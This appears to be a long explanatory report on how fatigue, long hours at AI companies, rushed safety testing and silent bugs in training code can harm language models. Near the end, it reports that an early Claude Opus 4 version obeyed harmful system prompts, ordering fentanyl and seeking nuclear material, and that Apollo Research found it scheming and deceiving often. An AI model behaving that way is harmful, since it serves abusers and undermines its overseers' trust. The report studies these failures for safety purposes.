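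A survey like this shows that the problem is widespread but can't measure its effect on code. Developers who struggle with fatigue are more likely to answer questions about it, and someone who has found a bug after a late night will readily connect the two. Sarkar and Parnin also observed nine professionals at work and found that typing speed, error rates, how long they stayed focused and increases in software quality warnings might help detect fatigue. With nine participants, they could only test whether the idea was feasible.

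*Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) is a much larger study that measured sleep and performance without relying on self-reports. It combined wristband data with Bing search records for 31,793 people in the United States over 18 months, covering more than three million nights of sleep. To measure performance, the researchers timed the gaps between keystrokes in the search box and the delay before people clicked on a result.

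After two nights in a row with less than six hours in bed, people typed 4.8% more slowly and took 7.3% longer to click the next day than after two longer nights. A single short night made typing 1.2% slower and clicking 2.7% slower. Typing speed took three days to return to normal after one short night and six days after two.

Much of the slow recovery may be due to continued lack of sleep, so the result doesn't show that the body needs six days to recover from two bad nights. People who'd had two short nights had 2.5 more, on average, in the following week, compared with 0.4 for those who had slept enough. The six-day figure is still useful to employers because it describes what happens when people return to their normal lives, where a free weekend after a crunch may not be enough.

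Althoff and colleagues statistically separated the influences on typing speed and found that it varied by 18% with the hour of the day and 19% with the time since waking, but only 5% with the time spent in bed. Performance was worst between about four and six in the morning, and it also declined towards the sixteenth hour awake, where the analysis stopped. Even people who had spent seven to eight hours in bed typed 7.3% more slowly the next day if they had gone to bed at least an hour later than usual.

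These are correlations, and an illness or a crying baby could both shorten the night and slow the typing. Typing speed is also a poor measure of judgement. A programmer who types 5% more slowly loses little and might make fewer mistakes. The researchers also looked at spelling errors and use of the backspace key, which showed similar but less precise patterns. They discarded all nights with less than four hours in bed, so their data leave out the most severe sleep loss.

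### Tracing a defect to the hour it was saved

Researchers can search the records programmers keep of their work for signs of fatigue. Most programmers use a version control system such as Git, which stores every *commit*, a saved set of changes, with its author and time. The record doesn't show which commits contained mistakes, so researchers identify them with the SZZ method (named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller), which works backwards from a repair.

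*Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, 2011) uses an invented example to show how a researcher can find buggy commits. The researcher first looks for commits that repair something and finds one with the message "I fixed a bug!", which changed a condition on line 100 from `i <= 128` to `i < 128`. The researcher then runs `git blame`, which shows which commit last changed each line. It identifies an earlier commit by someone called Bob, with the message "I hope this works." The method counts Bob's commit as buggy, and the researcher can look up the hour he made it.

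The original method found repairs by following links from commits to bug reports. Only 2.3% of repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have such links, so Eyolfson and colleagues searched for the word "fix" instead. They checked this search by reading 200 Linux commits. Of the commits it had picked out, 87% were real repairs, and it had found 73% of all the repairs in the sample.

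Mistakes of omission are harder to trace. If the repair adds a missing line, there is no faulty line to trace, so the researchers blame whoever wrote the line before it. For a missing `optimizer.zero_grad()`, that would be the author of `optimizer.step()`. This is probably right if one person wrote the whole loop at once, but wrong if someone else deleted the `optimizer.zero_grad()` line a year later. The method also counts code as buggy if it was correct when written and needed changing only because the requirements had changed. It also misses every defect that nobody has found. In Linux, repaired defects had lasted 1.38 years on average.

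### Are late-night commits worse?

A later and larger study by Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, applied the method to Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the Xorg server, which draws windows on a screen. It used the local time of the person who made each commit.

| Share of commits that proved buggy | All hours | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 8 a.m. to noon |
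|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg server | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

The pattern is the same in all three projects, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. Commits made after midnight were buggy about a third more often than those made in the morning. Even if tiredness explained that entire gap, it would account for only about a quarter of the buggy commits made after midnight.

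Tiredness probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the people who commit code at night differ from those who commit in the morning. In the Linux data from the 2011 study, developers with less than two years on the project made more of the commits between midnight and 2 a.m., and their commits were buggy about 30% of the time, against 21% for more experienced developers. Experience can't explain the whole gap either, since late commits were buggier than average within both groups. People may also stay up to finish a large or difficult change or to make an urgent repair, and such changes could go wrong more often at any hour.

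The time of a commit also marks only the end of a piece of work that may have taken days. In PostgreSQL, it is usually the time when someone accepted the change, and that person is often not its author. Some people are also at their best late in the day. Althoff and colleagues found that habitual early sleepers typed slowest at about four in the morning, and late sleepers between six and seven. *TGIF*, an analysis of 4,549 code repositories, found that the share of night and weekend commits rose slightly between 2015 and 2024, and interpreted this as a sign of more flexible working hours.

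In *Enhancing Just-In-Time Defect Prediction Models with Developer-Centric Features*, Guglielmi, D'Aguanno and colleagues used developers' recent habits to try to predict which commits would turn out to be buggy. Information about when people worked was more useful than most of the other information they added. They single out the finding that developers who did more of their work between 2 and 6 p.m. tended to introduce more bugs. If fatigue at night were the main influence on code quality, one would expect night work to stand out instead.

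Eyolfson and colleagues decline to guess what caused the pattern they found. They suggest that developers double-check late-night commits before making them, which takes little effort and is sensible whatever the cause.

### What happened when hospitals shortened shifts

The best way to find out whether long hours cause errors is to shorten some people's hours at random and count the mistakes. Nobody seems to have done this with programmers, but hospitals have done it with junior doctors, who traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more.

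Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published the best-known trial of long shifts in 2004. First-year doctors in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital worked either the traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, or one with no such shifts and fewer hours a week. They made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. Serious errors of diagnosis were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule.

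Later trials were less encouraging. In iCOMPARE, 63 American training programmes in internal medicine either kept a limit on the length of shifts or dropped it. Patients in the programmes without a limit were not appreciably more likely to die within 30 days. Deaths are a crude measure of errors, because most errors are not fatal. Both groups also had to stay within the same average of 80 hours a week, so the trial tested how to divide up the hours more than whether to reduce them.

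ROSTERS, which Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, gave the opposite result to the Boston trial. In six children's intensive care units, doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when their shifts lasted no more than 16 hours, compared with 79 when shifts lasted 24 hours or more. With the shorter shifts, errors rose in three units, fell in one and changed little in the other two. Each doctor also had more patients on the shorter schedule, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. Once the researchers allowed for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors.

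Tests of individual doctors suggest that long shifts do impair them. Two French studies in the review by Sun and colleagues found that doctors who had worked through the night did as well as rested ones at the card-sorting test, but had poorer working memory and processed information more slowly. In an Egyptian study, 50 trainee anaesthetists took a test that involved joining up numbers in order, then a harder version that alternated between numbers and letters. After a 24-hour shift they were about 15% slower at both, so the shift probably made them slower in general rather than specifically worse at switching.

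Together, the trials suggest that rest prevents errors but that a heavier workload can cancel the benefit. This should apply to programmers too. If a company sends its engineers home at six but keeps the same release date and task list, each engineer has more to do per hour, much as the ROSTERS schedule gave each doctor more patients. The engineers would be better rested but under more time pressure, and they might well save time by testing and reviewing less.

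Programmers can avoid working tired more easily than doctors can, because most code can wait until its author has slept. Intensive care patients need care through the night, so shorter shifts for doctors mean either more staff or more patients per doctor, as well as more handovers. Large training runs are an exception for programmers because they continue overnight and can fail at any hour. Whoever is on call then has to diagnose the fault while tired or hand it over to a colleague who knows less about the run.

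## Hours and release schedules at AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about working hours at AI companies comes from newspaper interviews. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) don't seem to publish their engineers' hours, and nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of those engineers. The interviews are good evidence that some people work extremely long weeks, especially before a release, but they aren't a reliable basis for estimating how many people do, and they don't link those hours to defects.

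### Who works the longest hours

*AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. A longer text of the article, reposted by the blogger JL (2025) in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks*, shows that this was a fairly small group. Many of them were improving core models or adding new abilities to products, and they often stayed at work after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. For many, the most intense periods came while they were working on a model or a new product. Some startups wrote an 80-hour week into their employment contracts.

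The BBC interviewed current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for a report in August 2026. According to TechSpot, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. One former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks. That person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except in the "sprints" before a release. If 70 hours was normal at OpenAI, people there started each push already tired and had little chance to recover afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

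These two reports may be biased in opposite directions. The Journal quoted senior people by name, and people who agree to that are likely to enjoy their jobs. The BBC relied partly on anonymous former employees, some of whom may have left because of the hours. Public boasting is another source of bias. Nathan Lambert, whose textbook on reinforcement learning was mentioned earlier, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that much of the social media talk about long hours is performance, but that enough of it is real.

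Other evidence is indirect. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites a jump in weekend takeaway orders on corporate cards in San Francisco, based on data from Ramp, which handles companies' expenses. This suggests that more people were working on Saturdays, but doesn't show their total hours or whether they worked on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That is at least 20 hours less than the Journal's top researchers were working. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, found that Cognition, a startup that makes an AI programmer, expected more than 80 hours a week.

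### What a 90-hour week leaves for sleep

The newspaper reports mostly describe long hours rather than lost sleep. To show how closely the two are related, the table spreads each working week evenly over seven days and sets aside seven hours a night for sleep.

| Hours worked per week | Hours worked per day | Hours left after work and seven hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| 70 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
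| 80 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 90 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 2.7 |

Someone working 90 hours a week could still sleep enough by giving up nearly everything else, and some researchers say they have done roughly that. Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said that people in the field had no time for friends or hobbies. A 100-hour week leaves barely enough time for sleep, and too little for anyone who takes a day off. Working those hours over six days means nearly 17 hours a day, which leaves little more than seven hours a night for sleeping, eating and getting home. By the end of such a day, a person would have been awake for more than 16 hours, which American transport investigators treat as a sign of susceptibility to fatigue.

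Working hours also vary from day to day. Someone who works until three in the morning to rescue a training run may be slower the next day, judging by the search-engine study, even if they make up the sleep later.

The weekly totals are estimates, and it is unclear what people count as work. Lambert lists running one more experiment, reviewing one more colleague's code and reading one more paper among the things that fill his time. An evening of reading papers is less tiring than an evening of debugging.

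AI companies could study how working hours and release schedules relate to defects by repeating Eyolfson and colleagues' Linux analysis on their own code. They could also compare defects in the weeks before a release with those in ordinary weeks. No company seems to have published such a study.

### Reviews, transfers and extra output

Some working conditions employees described could harm code even without fatigue. The former OpenAI employee told the BBC of regular "crisis meetings" and of "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. In Austin's model of the shortcut, harsh reviews raise C, the penalty for being the one who is late. If C doubled from 4 to 8, developers would benefit from shortcuts whenever fewer than three quarters of deadlines were unrealistic, up from half. One person's account can't establish how OpenAI judges its staff, but a company with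 such reviews should expect to hear less about problems.

Meta employees told the BBC that managers moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which workers called being "drafted". Some of these teams build infrastructure that measures how well models do human jobs, a kind of evaluation code. An engineer who joins such a team at short notice is in much the same position as the newcomers to Linux, whose commits are more often buggy. TechSpot adds that Meta has reportedly softened its approach, though it had already moved many people. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

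Employers so far seem to have taken the gains from AI tools as extra output, though the tools could in principle shorten working hours. Aparna Chennapragada, who runs Microsoft's AI products, told the Journal that the one working around the clock should be "your AI". Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, another account of the BBC report, describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, that followed hundreds of employees at a technology company for eight months. Those who used AI worked faster, but they also took on more tasks and worked longer days, partly because they had to check the AI's output. Stan (2026), in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*, reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff to put the time saved into building more products and called a question about more holiday instead "very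 dumb".

### One researcher's account of burnout

Lambert, who helps build Olmo, a family of open language models, says that his writing gets worse as he becomes more burnt out, and "My ability to spot technical dead ends goes with it." He thinks that overwork pushes people towards narrower, less creative approaches, and that without rest, mental sharpness can fade faster than physical performance. He rowed competitively at university and thinks AI researchers could learn from athletes, who treat rest as part of training.

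This is one man's judgement of himself, and he can't know how he would have done if he had been rested. It fits the laboratory finding that sleep-deprived people are slow to learn from bad results, and it comes from someone doing the work in question. If a team fails to see that an approach can't succeed and spends two weeks on it, the team also has two weeks less for everything that follows, including the tests.

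Lambert also explains why the work has become harder to do while tired. Around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the training that turned a raw language model into an assistant had two or three distinct stages. Now teams produce many checkpoints (saved versions of a model), which they merge, split and train further in different orders, and someone has to remember what went into each one. Lambert finds that the systems have become more complex and numerically sensitive, and that each improvement takes more effort or computing power than it did a year before.

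Some of the late hours go into reviewing colleagues' code, so simply sending everyone home earlier could remove a check along with the fatigue.

### Long hours by choice

Many of the Journal's interviewees said the grind had worn them down, but they also said repeatedly that they had chosen it. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, called his subject the most interesting scientific question in the world and said his company's concern for ethical AI drove him to work hard. Sewak said she didn't want to leave good ideas unexplored. Orosz points to money as well, noting that many people would happily work 80-hour weeks for one to three years if they expected to leave with $10 million.

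Choice over working hours could affect the quality of the work. Unlike someone assigned to a night shift, engineers who set their own hours can stop when they notice they are making mistakes. They may also see the deadline as a challenge, and the limited survey evidence links that kind of pressure with better decisions.

But wanting to be awake doesn't restore attention. The sleep-deprived students in the Italian experiment were all volunteers, and their work still suffered. Batson's description of the work suggests why a sensible person might keep going too long. Researchers often don't know what training will produce until it is finished, so training is hard to plan around, and Sewak said there was no "natural stopping point".

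Lambert believes the best researchers feel they must work long hours or fall behind. When one person works late, the pace rises for everyone else, even if they would all prefer to go home at six.

### The case for small teams

A serious argument against hiring twice as many engineers and halving their hours is that larger teams need more discussion to make decisions. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes a memo from Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision".

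Ten people working 80 hours a week supply the same 800 hours as twenty people working 40, but they form only 45 possible pairs who might need to keep each other informed, compared with 190 among twenty. Each conversation can cause a misunderstanding, such as when one engineer writes a score in which higher is better and another reads it as an error rate. An expert who knows the whole pipeline may also notice that a change to the data will break a grader three steps later, when two specialists would each have seen only half of the problem.

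Wang promised faster decisions but not fewer defects, and wrote in the same memo that each person would be "more load-bearing". When a load-bearing engineer is exhausted, few colleagues know the code well enough to catch the mistakes, and a small team has fewer people who can review a change with fresh eyes. Lambert reports that work one or two people used to manage now takes whole teams, so the choice may often be between a large tired group and a large rested one. A small group is probably better at designing a pipeline and a larger one at checking it, but that is a guess, because nobody has published defect counts for either.

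### Safety tests with a launch date

The best-documented case of hurried safety testing at an AI company is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 Omni, or GPT-4o, in spring 2024. In a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal carried, three anonymous people said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol in time for a May launch. The protocol was meant to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model teaching people to build bioweapons. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

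A representative of the OpenAI team responsible for these tests largely confirmed the timetable. The representative called the timing "squeezed" and said that the team was rethinking its whole approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, which reported that the company compressed the testing into a single week. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but, as Windows Central reported, admitted that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published in August, states that the company thoroughly evaluates new models before deploying them.

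The two sides agree that the tests were rushed but disagree about whether they were good enough. The protocol was new, and people using a procedure for the first time need time to find its flaws. A week could be plenty for automated tests that the team had run many times before. The episode is strong evidence of pressure on a safety check, but the press accounts don't identify a danger that the tests missed, so it is weak evidence that the pressure caused harm.

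The rethinking did not lead to longer tests in every case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for safety evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is a reasonable defence, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automation also makes the result depend more on the evaluation harness and less on people who might notice something odd. These reports describe 2024 and 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training in 2026.

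### Testers outside the companies

Governments also test frontier models, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on developers' own checks. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main bodies that do this testing, are under strain as well. According to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), a Korean summary of a September 2026 Financial Times report, several of the institute's employees had taken leave for mental-health reasons or sought professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the speed at which the technology was spreading and improving.

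Those causes call for different remedies. More staff or more notice would ease the testing schedule but would do little for someone who lies awake worrying about what the models can do. The summary gives no working hours and no sign that any test went wrong. Staff leave still poses a practical risk, because when several testers are away, the others have more to do before the next release, and the developer normally sets the release date.

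## How errors in training pipelines stay hidden

Tests before a release are often the first real chance to notice a mistake made months earlier, because training gives little sign of it. When a payroll program has a fault, somebody gets the wrong pay and complains, but a faulty training pipeline usually produces a model that works, only somewhat worse or differently than it should. Nobody has a correct copy to compare it with.

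### Why the loss keeps falling

The optimiser, the part of the code that adjusts the weights, lowers the loss from wherever it starts, so it partly repairs damage caused by other parts of the code. In autumn 2026, Wen and colleagues examined how one training library loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The loading code had swapped rows and columns in some of the model's tables of weights. The tables were square, so they still fitted and nothing crashed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which means the model gave the correct next token a (geometric) average probability of about one in 26 million instead of about 23%. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. An engineer who knew the right starting loss would have seen the problem at once, but a newly released model has no earlier run to compare with.

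Other defects barely affect the loss. One memory-saving option stored weights in a number format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 could then change only in steps of about 0.0001, so an adjustment of 0.000005 was rounded away. As a result, 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old values. The remaining weights still changed, the model still learned something, and the loss looked normal.

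In another model, one group of weights received eight times the correct gradient. Adam, the most common optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels an error like that. This limits the damage but also makes the error harder to see. A fault that affects only a few documents is also hard to see, because it barely changes the loss, which is averaged over a great many tokens.

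Even a serious fault can therefore last for days. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, trained for three and a half months on 384 processors. Slides by Jiang and colleagues describe how copies of the weights that should have stayed identical across processors diverged while the loss curve looked normal. The engineers took ten days to notice the problem and four more to find and fix its cause. The divergence also made saved versions of the model invalid.

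### Chance differences and expensive repeats

A disappointing test score could indicate a defect, but scores also vary by chance. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical training runs with the same random seed differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points. A team whose new model scores a point lower than expected can reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

Repeating the run would settle the matter, but one repeat isn't enough. Suppose scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, and a defect lowers the average by one point. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

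n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16

runs with the defect and another 16 without it. That is feasible for a small model like nanochat, but few teams could pay for 32 full runs of a large one. They test on smaller models and shorter runs instead, and some faults appear only at full size, after many steps or with very long documents.

The faulty code may also belong to someone else. A company's pipeline depends on many libraries, which separate teams write and update on their own schedules. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found in three training frameworks, 27 were in libraries that the frameworks depend on. The company's engineers could not have found any of those 27 by reviewing their own code.

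### What kinds of mistake people make

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues collected faults from deep learning systems, which use many-layered neural networks. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They found 375 examples of 92 types of fault, which they sorted into five groups.

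| Group | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The type or structure of the network | Too many layers |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type or format of the numbers going in | A table with rows and columns swapped |
| Training | The data, settings, loss, optimiser or testing | Wrong labels on the training data |
| GPU usage | The handling of the processors | A faulty transfer of data |
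| API | The use of a library's functions | A missing call, such as the forgotten `zero_grad()` |

Training errors are the largest group, and most of the examples came from the interviews. The online sources often described arrays of the wrong shape, while the interviewees talked more about missing data preparation, too little data and wrong labels. This difference makes sense because a wrong shape usually produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a forum, while training on bad labels produces a poor model without any error message.

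A follow-up survey of 21 other developers had similar results. Two thirds had encountered wrong shapes, and none of those said these errors took much effort to find and fix. Nearly all had encountered problems with training data, and 78% of those said these took a lot of effort. Occasionally a wrong format also goes unnoticed. One interviewee had loaded images with their colour channels in the wrong position and said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

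The taxonomy leaves out ordinary programming mistakes, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point, and these seem to be far more common. When Humbatova and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 repairs and bug reports from deep-learning projects, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning itself. The taxonomy therefore doesn't show which mistakes programmers make most often. Researchers still use it. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), which compares real faults with planted ones, sorts them by the same categories.

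Faults can also lie inside the frameworks that developers build on. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular interface to Google's TensorFlow library, and found 77 reproducible silent errors. The largest group, 30%, were wrong calculations. Another 21% were settings that didn't take effect properly. For example, one programmer set the learning rate to zero, but the weights kept changing. About 13% involved saving and reloading. One user trained a tiny model until it got every example right, saved it, immediately reloaded it and found that it got half of them wrong.

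Most of the 15 or so errors that displayed a wrong message were harmless, including one that filled the screen with hundreds of thousands of equals signs. But more than half of the wrong calculations got the highest of four impact ratings because they changed the model's results.

These 77 are about 7% of the reports. A different study of 1,000 repaired bugs in four frameworks, which Wen and colleagues cite, found that 24% gave wrong results without a crash. The two studies selected their bugs differently, so the difference between the percentages means little. Both figures probably understate the problem, because silent errors are counted only after someone notices them.

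### Counts from large-model code

Among recent studies of the code for training large language models, the one at Amazon is unusually informative because Wen and colleagues looked for problems before anyone had complained. In September and October 2026 they tested five newly released models in three frameworks, and 32 of the 61 problems they found were silent.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
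|---|---|---|
| The training text, or the marking of which tokens to learn from, differed from the official version | 12 | 11 |
| A layer gave wrong results or stopped when split across processors, or in other special settings | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Adjustments to the weights were lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 |
| Training resumed from a different state than the saved one | 5 | 5 |
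| Converting the model between file formats altered it | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 |

Data preparation stands out because 11 of its 12 problems were silent. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the code that marked which tokens to learn from left out the one that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The rest of each conversation was correct, and the loss fell as usual. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed every whole-run check. Engineers found nearly all the silent problems by testing one part of the pipeline at a time against a trusted answer. One would expect the most trouble with newly released models, so these counts don't give the rate for mature code.

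Testing only the model misses most silent errors, according to *torchtest2* (2026). In two small collections of real bugs, 21 of the 27 silent ones were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop and data loading. Mature libraries also contain silent errors. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 known ones in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for large-scale training, and then found three more in the latest stable versions.

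Reinforcement learning adds another source of hidden errors because one program, the inference engine, writes answers and another, the trainer, adjusts the model's weights. *Ekka* (2026) collected 70 reports of silent errors in two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang. The largest share, 31%, came from the engine's own logic, and 19% came from rounding alone. If the engine and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer, the trainer bases its updates on figures that don't match the model it is adjusting.

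Systematic counts of errors in reinforcement-learning libraries seem to be scarcer, and most accounts come from practitioners. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a long series of failed runs on one or a few processors, including one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma notes that published papers mostly report successful runs. Researchers therefore have little evidence about how often training fails silently.

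### The averaging error of October 2024

A simple arithmetic error in *gradient accumulation* silently affected many of the widely used training libraries. This technique lets people train with large batches on processors with too little memory for them. The program works through several small batches, adds up their gradients and only then adjusts the weights. In an example from Hugging Face's user guide *Gradient accumulation*, four small batches of eight examples replace one batch of 32. Forgetting to call `zero_grad()` makes gradients add up in the same way by accident.

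The result should be the same as with one large batch. For a language model, the loss of a large batch is the total loss of all its tokens divided by the number of tokens. Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens to learn from and another has 90, with average losses of A and B. The correct combined loss is

(10A + 90B) / 100 = 0.1A + 0.9B

The libraries instead took the average within each small batch and then averaged the two averages:

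(A + B) / 2 = 0.5A + 0.5B

The short batch had five times its proper weight, and each of its tokens counted nine times as much as a token in the long batch. If A is 3 and B is 2, the correct loss is 2.1, but the libraries reported 2.5. If A is 2 and B is 3, the correct loss is 2.9, but they still reported 2.5. The two formulas agree when both batches have the same number of tokens.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) explains how the mistake in that last case arose. The libraries inherited the formula from code for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In pretraining, programmers pack the text into pieces of equal length, so averaging the averages is correct. In *fine-tuning*, which is further training on example answers, the answers differ in length, so the formula is wrong at almost every step.

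In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024), who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, describe how the error was discovered. A researcher named Zhaofeng first noticed in 2021 that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training with full batches, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered the problem in October 2024.

To check this, Daniel and Michael trained the same model with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each time accumulating enough batches to use 16 examples per adjustment. The five loss curves should have matched, but the loss was higher whenever they accumulated over more steps. Rounding error, a popular explanation, seemed unlikely because other researchers had got the same result with more precise arithmetic. When Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens, the curves matched, so the fault had to be in the division. They fixed it by counting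 the tokens in all the small batches before dividing.

They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. As the example above shows, the faulty loss can be too high or too low.

They published the repair on 15 October 2024, roughly three years after the error was first discovered, and two days later reported that they had worked with Hugging Face to correct its widely used training code. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues reported that verl, a reinforcement learning library, had not corrected the error until November 2025, and that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it. Tambon and colleagues had described the same arithmetic error in Keras in 2021, though there it distorted only the reported loss, not the training.

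The error lasted partly because its effect was small. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a model three times with the faulty formula and three times with the correct one. The average score on six tests rose from 48.3 to 49.1 with the correct formula, but the scores in each group had a standard deviation of nearly a point, so nobody comparing two ordinary runs would have noticed the error.

### A line in the wrong branch

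Limozin and colleagues found a more damaging error in DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that other training libraries use. One of its options saves memory by keeping the optimiser on the computer's main processor, so the program has to copy the gradients there. In simplified form, the faulty code did this for each small batch:

```
if micro_step_id > 0:
    add_to_stored_gradients()
else:
    store_gradients()
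    copy_gradients_to_cpu()
```

The first small batch is numbered 0, so the program copies its gradients. It adds up the gradients of the later batches correctly but never copies the total. With eight small batches per adjustment, seven eighths of the examples have no influence on the weights. Moving the last line out of the `else` branch fixes the error, because the line then runs every time.

DeepSpeed's developers introduced the error in September 2024, and it lasted about a year and a half. Repairing it raised the average test score from 48.3 to 53.4, which is far more than chance would explain. The error still went unnoticed, probably because people had no better score to compare theirs with. When Limozin and colleagues ran the same training in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, the average was 53.8, about the same as with the repaired code.

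In the meantime, the error had misled researchers. Several papers claimed that new methods of mixing example answers with reinforcement learning beat the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For some of these comparisons, the researchers had run the standard fine-tuning with the faulty code and their own method with verl, so the error lowered only the standard sequence's scores. With both errors fixed, the standard sequence scored 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best score reported for the new methods was 53.2. The faulty code caused only part of the gap, because the developers of that best-scoring method had also fine-tuned their comparison model at too low a learning rate.

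Some researchers had seen a likely symptom of the error. They reported that the model Llama-3.1-8B couldn't follow the usual instructions, so they gave it simpler ones. After correct fine-tuning, it could follow the usual instructions. The simpler instructions were a sensible workaround, and they left the researchers with no reason to look for the cause.

### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

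Missing data can change a model's behaviour even when every line of code is correct. Anthropic normally trains its models to refuse harmful system prompts (a system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model at the start of a conversation). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, reports that the company discovered it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

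Early versions of Opus 4 obeyed such instructions even in extreme cases. In simulations where a system prompt gave them the role of a shopping assistant for black markets, they ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. When prompts asked them to help sell sham medical products, they complied almost every time.

Anthropic's testers noticed that the model was too compliant before anyone knew about the missing data. They were looking mainly for other problems, such as hidden goals, and found the omission while investigating the compliance. The omission couldn't have shown up in the training loss, because every remaining example was fine.

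An outside organisation, Apollo Research, tested one of these early versions and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic believes that the model's obedience to harmful system prompts explains most, but not all, of this result.

Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other changes to training. It reports that the final model very rarely behaves this way, and that its compliance with the medical prompts fell back to the low level of earlier Claude models. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version.

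It is uncertain how much harm the omission did. Anthropic doesn't think it was the only cause, and the company made several repairs, so nobody can tell which helped most. The system card doesn't explain how the omission happened, but it shows that an error in assembling training data went unnoticed until people caught it by testing the model's behaviour before release.

The same model's pretraining text also included about 150,000 published transcripts from Anthropic's experiments on deceptive AI, without the prompts that explained the fictional setting. An early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company from those experiments, as if it were real. Anthropic largely removed this behavior with further training, but could no longer rely on tests based on those experiments.

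### What a rested reviewer might have caught

Nobody has shown these errors to rested and tired reviewers and counted how many each group found, so the following is a judgement.

A rested, unhurried reviewer would probably have caught the missing Claude dataset if they had a list of everything Anthropic meant to include. Comparing two lists is easy but dull, and people do that kind of check less well when they are tired. Without a list, the reviewer would have had little chance of noticing the omission, because nothing on the screen would have looked wrong.

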